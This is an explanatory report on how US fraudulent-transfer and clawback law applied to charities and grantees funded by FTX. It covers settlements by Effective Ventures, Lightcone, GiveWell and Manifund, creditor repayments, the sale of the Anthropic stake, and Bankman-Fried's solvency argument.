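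Section 544 of the Bankruptcy Code also lets the estate undo any payment that an actual unsecured creditor could have undone under state law. Many states allow challenges to payments made in the previous four years, which in this case reached back to November 2018, before FTX existed. The estate can undo all of a payment even if the creditor was owed less. In an example from Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox*, a creditor owed $500 could recover only $500 of a $1,000 payment outside bankruptcy, but a trustee could undo the whole payment.

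### Why good faith is not enough

Section 548(c) gives honest recipients a defence, but only up to the value of what they gave the debtor. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* uses the example of a buyer who pays $300,000 for a house that turns out to be worth $1 million. If the seller was insolvent, the estate can undo the sale, but an honest buyer keeps a claim on the house for the $300,000. A charity gave the donor no money or property, so it has no such claim, even if it acted honestly.

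A charity that has spent a grant on salaries can still owe all of it, because the estate can demand the value of a payment even when the original money is gone.

A binding grant agreement exposes a grantee to a preference claim, and it may not protect the grantee from a claim that FTX received no value for the payment. Under the Bankruptcy Code, paying the debt created by the agreement counts as value, but the estate can cancel promises as well as payments. If FTX received nothing for promising the grant, the estate could seek to cancel the promise first and then the payment.

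### Money that passes through several hands

Under section 550 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the estate can recover an avoided payment from the first recipient or from people who received the money later. *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* (Lowenthal, 2020) explains that someone who is merely passed the cash can be liable. Later recipients have a defence if they took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could undo the original payment. A charity's employees give it their work and its landlord gives it an office, so both are normally safe, as is anyone who later receives the money from them in good faith.

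FTX's grants came by several routes. Some grantees were first recipients because they got money directly from Alameda or North Dimension, which were both in bankruptcy. Others got it from FTX Foundation Inc., which was not in bankruptcy. To recover those grants, the estate would first have to undo the bankrupt company's payment to the foundation, and the date of that payment would determine whether it fell within the two-year lookback period. The estate might also have to trace the money if the foundation had mixed it with money from elsewhere.

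The foundation route therefore made a lawsuit harder, but it did not give the grantees a defence, because a grantee that gave nothing in return had not taken the money for value. A grant from an employee's donor-advised fund could have been much safer. If FTX paid the employee a normal salary for honest work, it received value for that money, and the estate would have had trouble undoing the salary to reach the later gift.

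Petters also gave through a foundation, and the receiver still got money back. MPR News' *Receiver recovers $7M in tainted Petters donations* (2010) reports that Miami University in Ohio and the Order of St. Benedict agreed to give up about $7 million that had come from the foundation. These were settlements, so they don't show whether a court would have ordered the money returned.

A bankruptcy court tested this in the case of Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a company that had paid a sales firm under an illegal agreement. One of the firm's owners, Floyd Calhoun Dent, received more than $38 million through the firm and gave some of it to churches. The trustee sued two of them, which had received more than $1.35 million and $375,000. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the claims, according to *A Trustee's Dilemma*, by Arrowsmith, who was the trustee, and Falabella, his lawyer. The churches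 had acted innocently, but the court would not add to the defences listed in section 550.

Some political campaigns gave their FTX money to charity after the collapse. Bloomberg Law's *Campaign Vendors Are the Next Clawback Targets in FTX Bankruptcy* suggests that firms a campaign had paid for services would probably have a defence against clawback, while the charities might not.

### The deadline for suing

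Section 546 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code sets the two-year deadline for bringing claims. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis explains that the period starts on the filing date when a company files voluntarily, as FTX did, so it ended on 11 November 2024. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations extended the deadline, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

Later recipients had less certainty. According to Bloomberg Law, section 550 sets a separate one-year limit for recovering money, which starts when a court undoes the original payment. In the Health Diagnostic Laboratory case, the trustee won the judgment against the sales firm in September 2021 and sued the churches in 2022. A group that got FTX money through another charity could in principle have faced a lawsuit after November 2024, if the estate had sued that charity in time and won.

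Grantees outside the United States also had to consider local law. One in New Zealand thought the estate might be able to bring a claim there for six years, though he doubted that it would hire local lawyers over a small grant. Enforcing an American judgment abroad is expensive, so it makes sense mainly for large sums.

### The 1998 law on charitable gifts

Congress has protected some gifts to charity. In the 1990s, trustees were trying to recover money that bankrupt people had given to their churches. The donors had often given out of sincere belief, but they had received nothing of financial value in return, so their gifts met the test for constructive fraud. Douglas Laycock, a law professor, warned Congress that 97% of consumer bankruptcies left nothing for creditors and that churches would become the creditors' main source of money.

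The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 stops an estate from treating a gift as constructive fraud if it was no more than 15% of the donor's gross income that year. Larger gifts are also protected if they fit the donor's usual practice. The same protection applies to claims under state law. For example, someone earning $80,000 can give $12,000 in a year without putting the charity at risk. If the same person gives $15,000 and has never given on that scale before, the charity can lose all of it. Payne and St. Amand describe an appeals court ruling, *In re McGough*, that the estate could take back the entire gift, not just the part above 15%.

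The law did almost nothing for FTX's grantees. It covers only gifts from a "natural person", meaning a human being, and the grantees' money came from companies. It also covers only gifts to charities and public bodies, so the many students and researchers with individual grants would have fallen outside it too. And it does not protect anyone from a claim of actual fraud. Laycock told Congress that innocent churches would still have to repay money in such cases, but that these were rare.

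The churches in the Health Diagnostic Laboratory case had received gifts from an individual, and they argued that the 1998 law protected them. The court rejected this argument because the law did not change section 550. A charity that got FTX money through a foundation or a wealthy individual would face the same obstacle.

### A worked example

Suppose Alameda gives an AI safety charity $1 million in July 2022. The charity suspects nothing. By November it has spent $600,000 on staff and rent, given $200,000 to a smaller research group, and has $200,000 left.

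The payment came more than 90 days before the bankruptcy and did not settle a debt, so it was not a preference. But it fell within the two-year period for fraudulent transfers, so the estate could have a claim if it can show that Alameda was insolvent in July or made the gift to cheat its creditors.

| Who has received the money | Most the estate can claim | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The charity | $1 million | None: it acted in good faith but gave Alameda nothing |
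| The research group | $200,000 | None: it received a gift |
| The charity's staff and landlord | $600,000 | Strong: they gave work and office space, in good faith |

The estate cannot collect the same money twice. If the research group pays $200,000, the charity's debt falls to $800,000. The charity has only $200,000 of the grant left, but the estate can also try to collect from the charity's other money, including unrestricted gifts from other donors. If the charity has no other money, the estate will probably settle for less than the full debt.

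If the research group had instead earned the $200,000 by running a survey for the charity at a fair price, it would have given value for the money and could probably keep it. The charity would still owe $1 million.

If Alameda had sent the $1 million to FTX Foundation Inc. in June, and the foundation had made the grant in July, the estate could pursue the foundation for the full amount or pursue the charity as a later recipient. It could collect only $1 million in total. The charity would benefit if the foundation had money to pay. Otherwise, the charity would be in much the same position as before.

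### How charities fared after Petters

Such claims tend to end in settlements, as they did in the Petters case. By late 2012 Doug Kelley, who was both receiver and bankruptcy trustee, had collected more than $13.3 million in 55 settlements with recipients of donations, according to the Star Tribune's *College of St. Benedict gets reprieve on return of $2 million* (2012). St. John's University in Minnesota repaid its full $2 million, and Rollins College in Florida repaid $900,000. Kelley took less from charities that had spent the money and couldn't afford to repay it all, and he dropped his claims against some of the smallest.

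The College of St. Benedict in Minnesota resisted. Petters had pledged it $3 million in 2003, and it had spent the $2 million it received on an arts centre. Kelley sued in April 2012. Two days later, Minnesota cut the time limit for recovering gifts from charities from six years to two, and the new limit applied to existing lawsuits. The judge, Kyle (2012), described the case in *Kelley v. College of St. Benedict* as a choice between two "losers". He ruled that only the government could sue under a federal debt law that Kelley had also relied on.

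After Kelley appealed, the college agreed to pay $600,000, or 30% of what it had received, according to Twin Cities Business' *St. Ben’s Settles Petters Clawback; Legal Costs Mounting*. Continuing the lawsuit would have been risky and expensive for both sides. Over about a week and a half around the time of the settlement, firms working on the wider Petters litigation requested roughly $3.5 million in fees. An estate has good reason to accept part of a claim when pursuing the rest could cost more than it brings in.

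Minnesota's new law did not protect every charity. In 2015 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota let the trustee continue with claims against three of them, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Ponzi scheme trustee may pursue charities*. Independent donors had given these charities the right to payments on loans to Petters's companies, so the payments were not simply gifts from Petters.

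### Should the law protect charities?

The case for more protection is that a charity usually can't see a donor's books and may have already spent the grant exactly as the donor asked. It then has to repay the grant with money from honest donors, who end up paying for someone else's fraud. The threat of repayment can also last for years, making it hard for the charity to know whether it can hire anyone.

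But creditors are often just as innocent, and a charity that keeps the money does so at their expense. Phelps (2012), in *Legislative Protection for Charities Caught by Ponzi Clawbacks*, recounts that Kelley said Minnesota's law could stop him from collecting between $200 million and $450 million, and feared it would make Petters's investors victims a second time. Arrowsmith and Falabella argue that a trustee has a duty to recover money for creditors and would struggle to justify dropping a large claim against a charity with weak defences.

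Habryka suggested on the EA Forum that Congress could extend the 1998 law to gifts from companies and foundations. He also thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" and said several judges had called for changes after ruling against charities. He had a stake in the question, since the FTX estate was suing over Lightcone's grants. Another commenter replied that the extension would not have helped much in a case like Lightcone's, because the law would still allow claims of actual fraud.

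The commenter also saw problems in choosing a limit for companies. A person's income gives a rough idea of how much they can afford to give, but a supermarket chain can have large sales and very little profit. If the law counted sales as income, 15% of sales could be several times the chain's profit. A limit that suited a software company might let a failing retailer give away money it owed its suppliers.

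Shortening the look-back period, as Minnesota did, would not have helped the Future Fund's grantees either. The fund made all its grants in less than a year, so even a one-year limit would have left every grant open to recovery. The commenter argued that a much shorter limit would give owners who knew their company was about to fail a reason to give away as much as they could, since most people would rather see their money go to charity than to their creditors.

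The commenter thought that, in fairness, any reform would have to leave the victims a meaningful recovery, because a charity had at least got some good out of the money it spent, while the victims had got nothing. One possibility was to give large gifts strong protection only if the donor company had passed a comprehensive audit. Charities would then have a reason to ask about the audit before accepting the money.

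## What the FTX estate recovered from charities, 2023 to 2026

By May 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. The figure comes from an independent examiner the bankruptcy court appointed that March to review the investigations into FTX. The money made little difference to creditors, since it was less than half a percent of the bankruptcy plan the court later approved, which was worth about $16 billion according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*. It mattered much more to the charities, because many had already spent their grants and few had a good legal defence.

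### Largest donations first

The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave the examiner a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. The firm had started with the largest donations and then moved to the next-largest group. A second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, worked with it on the smaller ones. Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in.

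It is unclear what the lawyers counted as smallest, because the estate sent demand letters to many people who had received less than $50,000. But a letter costs far less than a lawsuit. A commenter on the EA Forum put the rate for the estate's senior lawyers at $2,000 an hour. At that rate, 25 hours of work would cost as much as a $50,000 claim was worth, and a contested lawsuit can easily take longer. Some people would pay after getting a letter, so the estate had reason to write even to people it would never sue.

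Some of the better-known recipients agreed early on to return the money. Stanford University decided in September 2023 to return its FTX gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023). On the same day, lawyers for Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught law at Stanford, rejected the estate's allegations about money that FTX had transferred. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics. It promised in 2022 to return the money once it was clear who should receive it, and reached an agreement with the estate about a year later, in November 2023.

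### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, probably repaid more than any other charity. In late 2023 its two charities settled for a total of $26,786,503, everything FTX and the FTX Foundation had given them in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.54 million and the British one about $4.25 million. If the examiner's total includes both payments, they make up more than a third of what the estate had collected from non-profits by May 2024.

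The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. The estate gave up its claims to that money, so the charity repaid about 89% of the total it had received. Habryka posted the news of the American settlement on the EA Forum, where a commenter explained that the older money was harder to recover because most of it dated from 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, and the estate would have struggled to show that Alameda was already insolvent then. The commenter thought the estate would probably have lost a claim to the 2018 payments.

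The same commenter thought Effective Ventures had most likely repaid everything from 2022 because it had no workable defence. It may instead have expected to do well in court but feared the publicity. A more suspicious explanation was that the American charity wanted a settlement clause freeing it from handing over documents. The commenter thought this very unlikely, because the estate could still demand documents from the British charity, which probably knew most of the same things.

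Most of the American charity's FTX money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. The Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, had about $750,000 each. A settlement on this scale could have used up their budgets.

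Effective Ventures said that none of its projects would have to contribute any more money, and that new donations would not go towards the settlement. It paid with money that had come from FTX and money from one or more other donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. It did not name these donors or say how much came from each source. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If so, the largest funder of AI safety paid part of the settlement with money it could otherwise have granted to someone else.

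Effective Ventures had also passed some FTX money on to other people and organisations. When the estate's lawyers asked the court to approve the settlement, they wrote that suing many of the smaller recipients would not have been worth the cost, and that some might have had extra defences. The commenter warned against giving the second point much weight, since lawyers routinely mention such difficulties when seeking approval of a settlement. But the settlement helped these recipients, because Effective Ventures had repaid all of the 2022 money and the estate could not collect it twice.

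### Settlements without a lawsuit

FTX gave money to the New Venture Fund, an American charity that hosts other people's projects. The fund granted $1.5 million of it to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health and poverty. GiveWell never dealt with FTX over the grant, and it sent the money on to its top charities in May 2022.

The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half of the grant, minus their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, $125,000 less than half. In return, the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had ultimately received the money. GiveWell paid from its unrestricted funds, which are donations it can use for any purpose, so some of its other donors helped repay FTX's creditors, probably without knowing it.

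The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university researchers who work on threats to humanity's survival, also reached a settlement over returning its FTX money. It described the outcome on the EA Forum because many readers might face similar claims. One reader thought BERI's decision was good both ethically and strategically.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a large Californian charity through which many technology donors give. On 30 October 2024, 12 days before the estate's deadline for suing, FTX asked the court to approve settlements with the foundation and with Evolve, one of FTX's former banks. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports that the two settlements were worth about $21 million together, of which Evolve was to pay $12.77 million. That leaves about $8 million from the foundation.

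### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety would not voluntarily account for the grants it had received, so in 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena it, which would require it to produce documents and answer questions. The estate needed to know what the Center had done with the grants, and whether it had passed any of them on, before deciding whom to seek money from and how much.

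It is unclear whether the Center repaid anything. The estate later sued another grantee over about $500,000, so it probably did not drop its request to the Center. A private settlement seems most likely, but that is a guess.

### The lawsuit over Lightcone's grants

On 13 May 2024 FTX, Alameda and three related companies sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) also lists the FTX Foundation and two Lightcone entities as defendants. Lightcone Rose Garden owned the former hotel in Berkeley where Lightcone hosts conferences. The other entity had done nothing except receive $50 in its bank account, because Habryka had set it up for future projects that the FTX affair then delayed.

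The estate wanted back about $4.9 million that FTX had paid in 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) describes a $2 million grant in March and 14 later payments worth $2.9 million. Protos counts a $1 million deposit for the hotel separately, but the $4.9 million probably already includes it, since the grants came to only about $4 million.

The estate's claim included the deposit, which it treated as a loan that Lightcone had never repaid. As far as Habryka knew, the title company still had the money. The company had tried to send it back, but nobody answered at the address it had for North Dimension. It then asked Lightcone for advice, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. Habryka was frustrated that the estate was suing for money it could apparently just collect from the title company.

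He also denied that FTX had paid for the hotel, which cost $16.5 million. Lightcone has a mortgage on it and pays about $1 million a year in interest. But FTX did influence the purchase. Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he had never planned for the venue to cover its own costs.

#### Why the letters went unanswered

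According to the estate, CFAR ignored its messages for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate went to court in October to demand information. Habryka acknowledged that he had left some of the messages unanswered. Everyone he spoke to had told him to find a lawyer before talking to the estate. Because so much money was at stake, he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, who all told him to wait, as far as he could remember. It was not yet clear whether the estate could settle, and the estate could use anything he told it against Lightcone.

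Habryka came to think this advice was a mistake. He considered "my lawyer told me so" a bad excuse for immoral behaviour in general, but he did not feel very guilty about his own decision because the stakes were high and the lawyers agreed. The advice was reasonable for a charity expecting a lawsuit, but silence made the lawsuit more likely because the estate had a deadline and no other way to find out what Lightcone could pay.

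#### The rejected offer and the settlement

Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had in assets and cash. Habryka said this was more than the FTX money Lightcone had not yet spent or committed when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected the offer and made no counteroffer.

The offer was worth about 17.5 cents for each dollar of the grants. A commenter on the forum asked whether it would also have ended the estate's claims against CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, the commenter argued, Lightcone's bank balance was a poor measure of what the estate should accept, because the other defendants might have been able to pay more. Habryka could not answer without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice. If the offer did cover the other defendants, that may explain why the estate turned down most of Lightcone's cash.

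The two sides agreed in June 2024 to give the defendants more time to respond, and they settled before the end of the year. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, which was about 43% of its FTX grants and $1 million more than it had offered. It also spent about $600,000, or roughly 15% of the grants, on legal fees.

Lightcone did not have $1.7 million for the settlement, so Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided it, mostly as an advance on later donations. The advance was $1.29 million rather than the full settlement because Tallinn thought the lower figure was fairer. He expected to pay only half of any future grant that the fund's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until the unpaid halves added up to the advance, which would take almost $2.6 million in recommended grants.

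In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka described this as using later donations to pay for work that Lightcone had already done with FTX's money. Readers of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had benefited from that work in 2022, and the field then paid for it again. The estate got much more than Lightcone could have paid alone, so a charity with one rich supporter can be worth suing even when it has little money of its own.

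Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year defending Lightcone against the lawsuit. He had wanted to create a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024, but thought an organisation FTX was suing was a particularly bad place to start one. At the end of 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and was asking the public for $3 million.

### Manifold and Manifund

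The estate sued Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company, on 8 November 2024 (OffshoreAlert, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc*, 2024), three days before the deadline. It sought $508,000, slightly more than the Future Fund's $500,000 grant for Manifold's charity market.

In July 2025 the estate added Manifold for Charity, the non-profit now called Manifund, to the case as a defendant and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. According to Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, the two sides had not settled by mid-September 2026, when Manifund announced it had hired Caroline Ellison.

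The increase of exactly $1 million matches the investment that a Future Fund regrantor had recommended in Manifold Markets. If the estate is trying to recover that investment, Manifold can argue, as Lightcone and Effective Ventures could not, that FTX got a stake in a company in return for its money. The estate could reply that the stake was worth much less than $1 million. Manifold's argument would not help with the $500,000 grant.

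Manifund may also be able to object that the estate added it as a defendant too late, eight months after the two-year deadline. Courts sometimes allow late additions if the new claim concerns the same events as the original and the new defendant should have known that the plaintiff left it out by mistake. Manifold Markets and its charity had the same founders and very similar names, which could help the estate on both points. It is unclear whether Manifund has contested the addition.

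Piancey thought it looked bad for a charity to withhold money from creditors, and pointed out that Manifund had given almost $20 million to nearly 500 projects. This is a little unfair, because much of that money probably came from donors who intended it for particular projects or regrantors, and Manifund could not necessarily have used it to settle a lawsuit. The estate's demand equals about 8% of everything Manifund has granted, so losing the case could be a serious problem for an organisation that gives away most of what it receives.

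### Other disputes after the deadline

After the court approved the bankruptcy plan, the FTX Recovery Trust took over the estate's remaining claims. One was against Goodly Labs, another non-profit, which asked the court to dismiss the case. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware did not rule on that request until 27 February 2026, in its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026). A charity that did not settle could therefore spend more than a year in court before learning whether the case would continue.

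The trust was more willing to drop some larger claims. In July 2025 it agreed to end six lawsuits over about $28.75 million in political donations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025). Most of the money had gone to groups aligned with the Republican Party. The groups may still have returned some of it, because parties often drop a lawsuit after agreeing on a payment.

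One former customer also tried to recover nearly $700,000 that he had donated to FTX's charity. Law360 reported that a judge rejected his claim in August 2025 because he had not shown that the estate had recovered the money from the charities that received it.

The trust did worse in a dispute with Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving. The bankrupt company owed him a bonus, and the trust objected to his wish that $650,000 of it go to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that represents volunteers in medical trials. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Owens ruled on 20 January 2026 that the trust had no credible basis for objecting. She also thought the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and it faced sanctions, according to Law360. *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's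 Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), also from Bloomberg Law, reports that the trust gave notice on 22 January that it would appeal to a federal district court.

This money differed from a Future Fund grant because Rheingans-Yoo had earned it and was himself a creditor. But the trust was willing to fight over a sum not much larger than its original claim against Manifold, so grantees could not assume that it would ignore amounts below a million dollars.

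### Why some charities paid more than others

The table leaves out Stanford and ProPublica, which agreed to return their gifts, and the Alignment Research Center, which gave back its grant voluntarily.

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Estate's claim | Repaid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, American charity | About $25.2M, of which $22.54M in 2022 | The 2022 money, after it gave up the rest | About $22.54M | Settled in 2023 |
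| Effective Ventures, British charity | About $4.25M in 2022 | About $4.25M | About $4.25M | Settled in 2023 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Unclear | Unclear | About $8M | Settled in October 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | A request for information in 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| CFAR and Lightcone | About $4M, plus a $1M deposit held by a title company | About $4.9M | $1.7M | Settled in 2024 |
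| GiveWell | $1.5M, through the New Venture Fund | Half of the grant, minus costs | $625,000 | Settled in 2024 |
| Manifold and Manifund | About $1.5M | At least $1,508,000 | No known payment | In court in September 2026 |
| BERI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Settled |
| Goodly Labs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In court in February 2026 |

Legal defences explain only a few of these differences. Most of the charities had received their money shortly before the bankruptcy and had given FTX nothing in return. The main exceptions are Effective Ventures, which had received older payments that the estate stopped trying to recover, and perhaps Manifold, which had received an investment.

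A charity's access to other money seems to have mattered more. Effective Ventures still had some FTX money and at least one donor willing to help. It also housed several projects that needed to keep raising money, and donors might have stayed away if they feared their gifts would go to FTX's creditors. Lightcone had spent nearly all its grants, and Open Philanthropy had refused to help it with a settlement. If Habryka was right that Open Philanthropy paid on Effective Ventures' behalf, that funder's decisions help explain why Effective Ventures repaid everything and Lightcone repaid less than half.

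GiveWell repaid about 42% of its grant, almost the same share as Lightcone, but it paid that little mainly because another charity, the New Venture Fund, was supposed to pay a similar amount. If the fund did, the estate recovered more than 80% of the money.

Cooperating does not seem to have gotten charities smaller settlements. Effective Ventures settled without a lawsuit and repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, while Lightcone left letters unanswered, went to court and paid less than half. Lightcone's weak finances probably account for much of that difference. A charity that could afford to pay would have gained little by copying Lightcone, since legal fees and the loss of a year of its director's time would have offset most of the savings.

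The known settlements may also make the estate look tougher than it usually was, because a charity that repays everything has more reason to publicize the terms than one that negotiated a large discount. The estate had to file only its larger settlements publicly, so most of the deals behind the examiner's $70 million are hard to compare with the known ones.

Grant size mattered most for individuals and small projects, many of which the estate apparently decided were not worth suing. Most of those it had not sued by the November 2024 deadline were safe, though few could have known beforehand that it would leave them alone. One grantee who commented on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* had expected the grant to be too small to interest the estate. After the deadline passed, the grantee gave all of the money to GiveWell's fund for its top charities and to GiveDirectly,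 which sends cash to people in poverty.

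## Repaid creditors, the Anthropic shares and whether grants ought to be returned

Most FTX customers have got back more dollars than the company owed them on the day it failed. By July 2026 creditors had received about $10 billion, and a fifth round of about $900 million was due to begin on July 31. Few people expected this in November 2022, when about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried treats the repayments as proof that FTX was never insolvent. They also raise the question of whether grantees who returned their money needed to.

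### What creditors received

EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that customers of FTX's international and American exchanges had so far received 105% of their claims, lenders and general creditors 103%, and holders of "convenience" claims 120%. Convenience claims are small ones that the estate pays off quickly to save work. These rates apply only to claims that the estate has accepted, from people who have passed its checks. Some claims are still in dispute, so some customers may have received nothing yet.

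The amount above 100% compensates customers for the wait, but for most of them it is small. An extra 5% after more than three and a half years is a little over 1% a year, which is less than inflation.

Customers who held crypto also lost more than the percentages suggest. The court converted every claim into dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy court needs a common measure to divide the same money between a customer with bitcoin, a customer with dollars and a law firm with an unpaid bill. But crypto prices were very low that week, partly because of FTX's collapse.

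A customer with ten bitcoins on the exchange, for example, had a claim of about $169,000, because bitcoin stood at about $16,900 on the filing date. At 105%, the customer received about $177,000. On 20 November 2026 bitcoin traded at about $58,800, so the payout would have bought about three bitcoins. The trust paid in instalments, and any instalment that arrived when bitcoin's price was higher would have bought even less per dollar. A customer with $169,000 in cash on the exchange also received about $177,000, and so lost little except time.

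### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's companies committed $500 million to Anthropic in October 2021, when it was less than a year old. According to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), the money came from FTX customers' deposits, and in 2022 it became about 44.5 million shares, or 13.6% of the company. Anthropic then issued new shares to other investors, which reduced the stake to 7.84% by 2024.

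A judge approved a sale in February 2024, and the estate sold its Anthropic shares in two transactions that year for about $1.34 billion, or $30 each. The buyers included an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, the Ford Foundation, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*).

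Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports an offer price of $83 and a first-day close of $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. At the closing price FTX's old stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion, 32 times what the estate got for it. (This counts each share sold in 2024 as ten of the shares now trading. Without that adjustment the answer would be only $4.3 billion, far too small a part of the company for a stake that had been 7.84% two years earlier.)

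In October, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) had given a much higher estimate by applying the 7.84% to a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic had kept issuing shares after 2024, so by the time it went public the same holding would have been about 3.4% of the company.

Bankman-Fried criticised the estate's administrators over the sale in an interview that November. In hindsight the sale was very expensive, since $43.3 billion is well over twice the value of the whole bankruptcy plan. But it was a reasonable decision in 2024, because the estate got 2.7 times what FTX had paid, creditors had been waiting more than a year for cash, and keeping the shares would have meant betting creditors' money on one young AI company without asking them. Perhaps the estate could have offered shares to creditors who wanted them,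 but transfer restrictions would have made that difficult.

Judgments of the estate's other early sales also depend heavily on the date chosen for comparison. In 2024 the estate sold between 25 and 30 million tokens of the cryptocurrency Solana for about $64 each. It had to accept a low price because the buyers couldn't trade the tokens until later. When Solana reached $293 in January 2025, the sale looked like a bad mistake. On 20 November 2026 Solana was back at $68.50, only 7% above the sale price.

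### Was FTX solvent?

Bankman-Fried says FTX had enough assets all along and ran out of cash only because too many customers withdrew at once. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* reproduces a November 2025 tweet in which he defined solvency as having more assets than liabilities. He added that even the estate had admitted FTX met this test before, on and after the filing date.

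White calls this definition his own invention, though the Bankruptcy Code also compares a company's debts with its property "at a fair valuation". But the valuation has to be for the date in question, and nobody in November 2022 would have paid 2026 prices for Anthropic shares.

Parker recounts Bankman-Fried's testimony that he deleted his tweet saying FTX's assets were fine when he learned that the market crash had cut Alameda's assets net of debts from $10 billion to just above zero. So by his own account Alameda was barely solvent that week, and a fair valuation of its FTX-linked tokens would probably have put that figure below zero.

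FTX also could not pay its customers when they asked for their money. It had told them that their deposits were there, unlike a property developer who is rich but short of cash and has deceived no one.

The estate could pay everyone partly because its assets rose in value while its debts stayed fixed. Its Solana tokens were worth about $16 each when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it sold them for four times as much, raising at least $1.6 billion. The Anthropic shares raised less, $1.34 billion. White writes that they substantially helped to fund the repayments, which is true, but that sum is only about an eighth of the roughly $10 billion paid by July 2026. The $840 million profit on the shares would have covered about a tenth of the $8 billion shortfall.

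The customer with ten bitcoins still had a claim for $169,000, however high the price of bitcoin rose. If the estate had owed customers their actual coins, a rising market would have increased its debts along with its assets, and it might well have been unable to repay them in full.

Bankman-Fried's argument is strongest as a claim about what would have happened without the run. If FTX had survived and kept its Anthropic stake, the shares alone would now cover the missing deposits five times over. That may be true, but it assumes that FTX could have lasted another four years when its lenders were already demanding their money back. It also treats the profit as belonging to FTX. If customers' money bought the shares, the customers have at least as good a claim to the gain, and they had never agreed to take the risk.

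In a clawback case against a charity, a court would ask whether Alameda was solvent on the day it made the grant, so Anthropic's 2026 share price would not have helped the charity.

### The criminal case

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Much of his appeal rested on the solvency argument. He complained that Kaplan had stopped him from showing the jury how valuable his investments had become.

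The three appeal judges unanimously rejected this on 12 June 2026, as Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) reported. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that lying to obtain someone's money is fraud even if the liar doesn't want to leave that person poorer. FTX's customers were therefore victims from the moment their money went to Alameda. Parker wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether the assets Alameda bought rose in value later.

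At the November 2025 hearing, the judges suggested that the $11 billion forfeiture might be unconstitutionally large, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. They later acknowledged that many victims might be fully compensated, but upheld the forfeiture because Congress had tied it to the offender's gains rather than the victims' losses.

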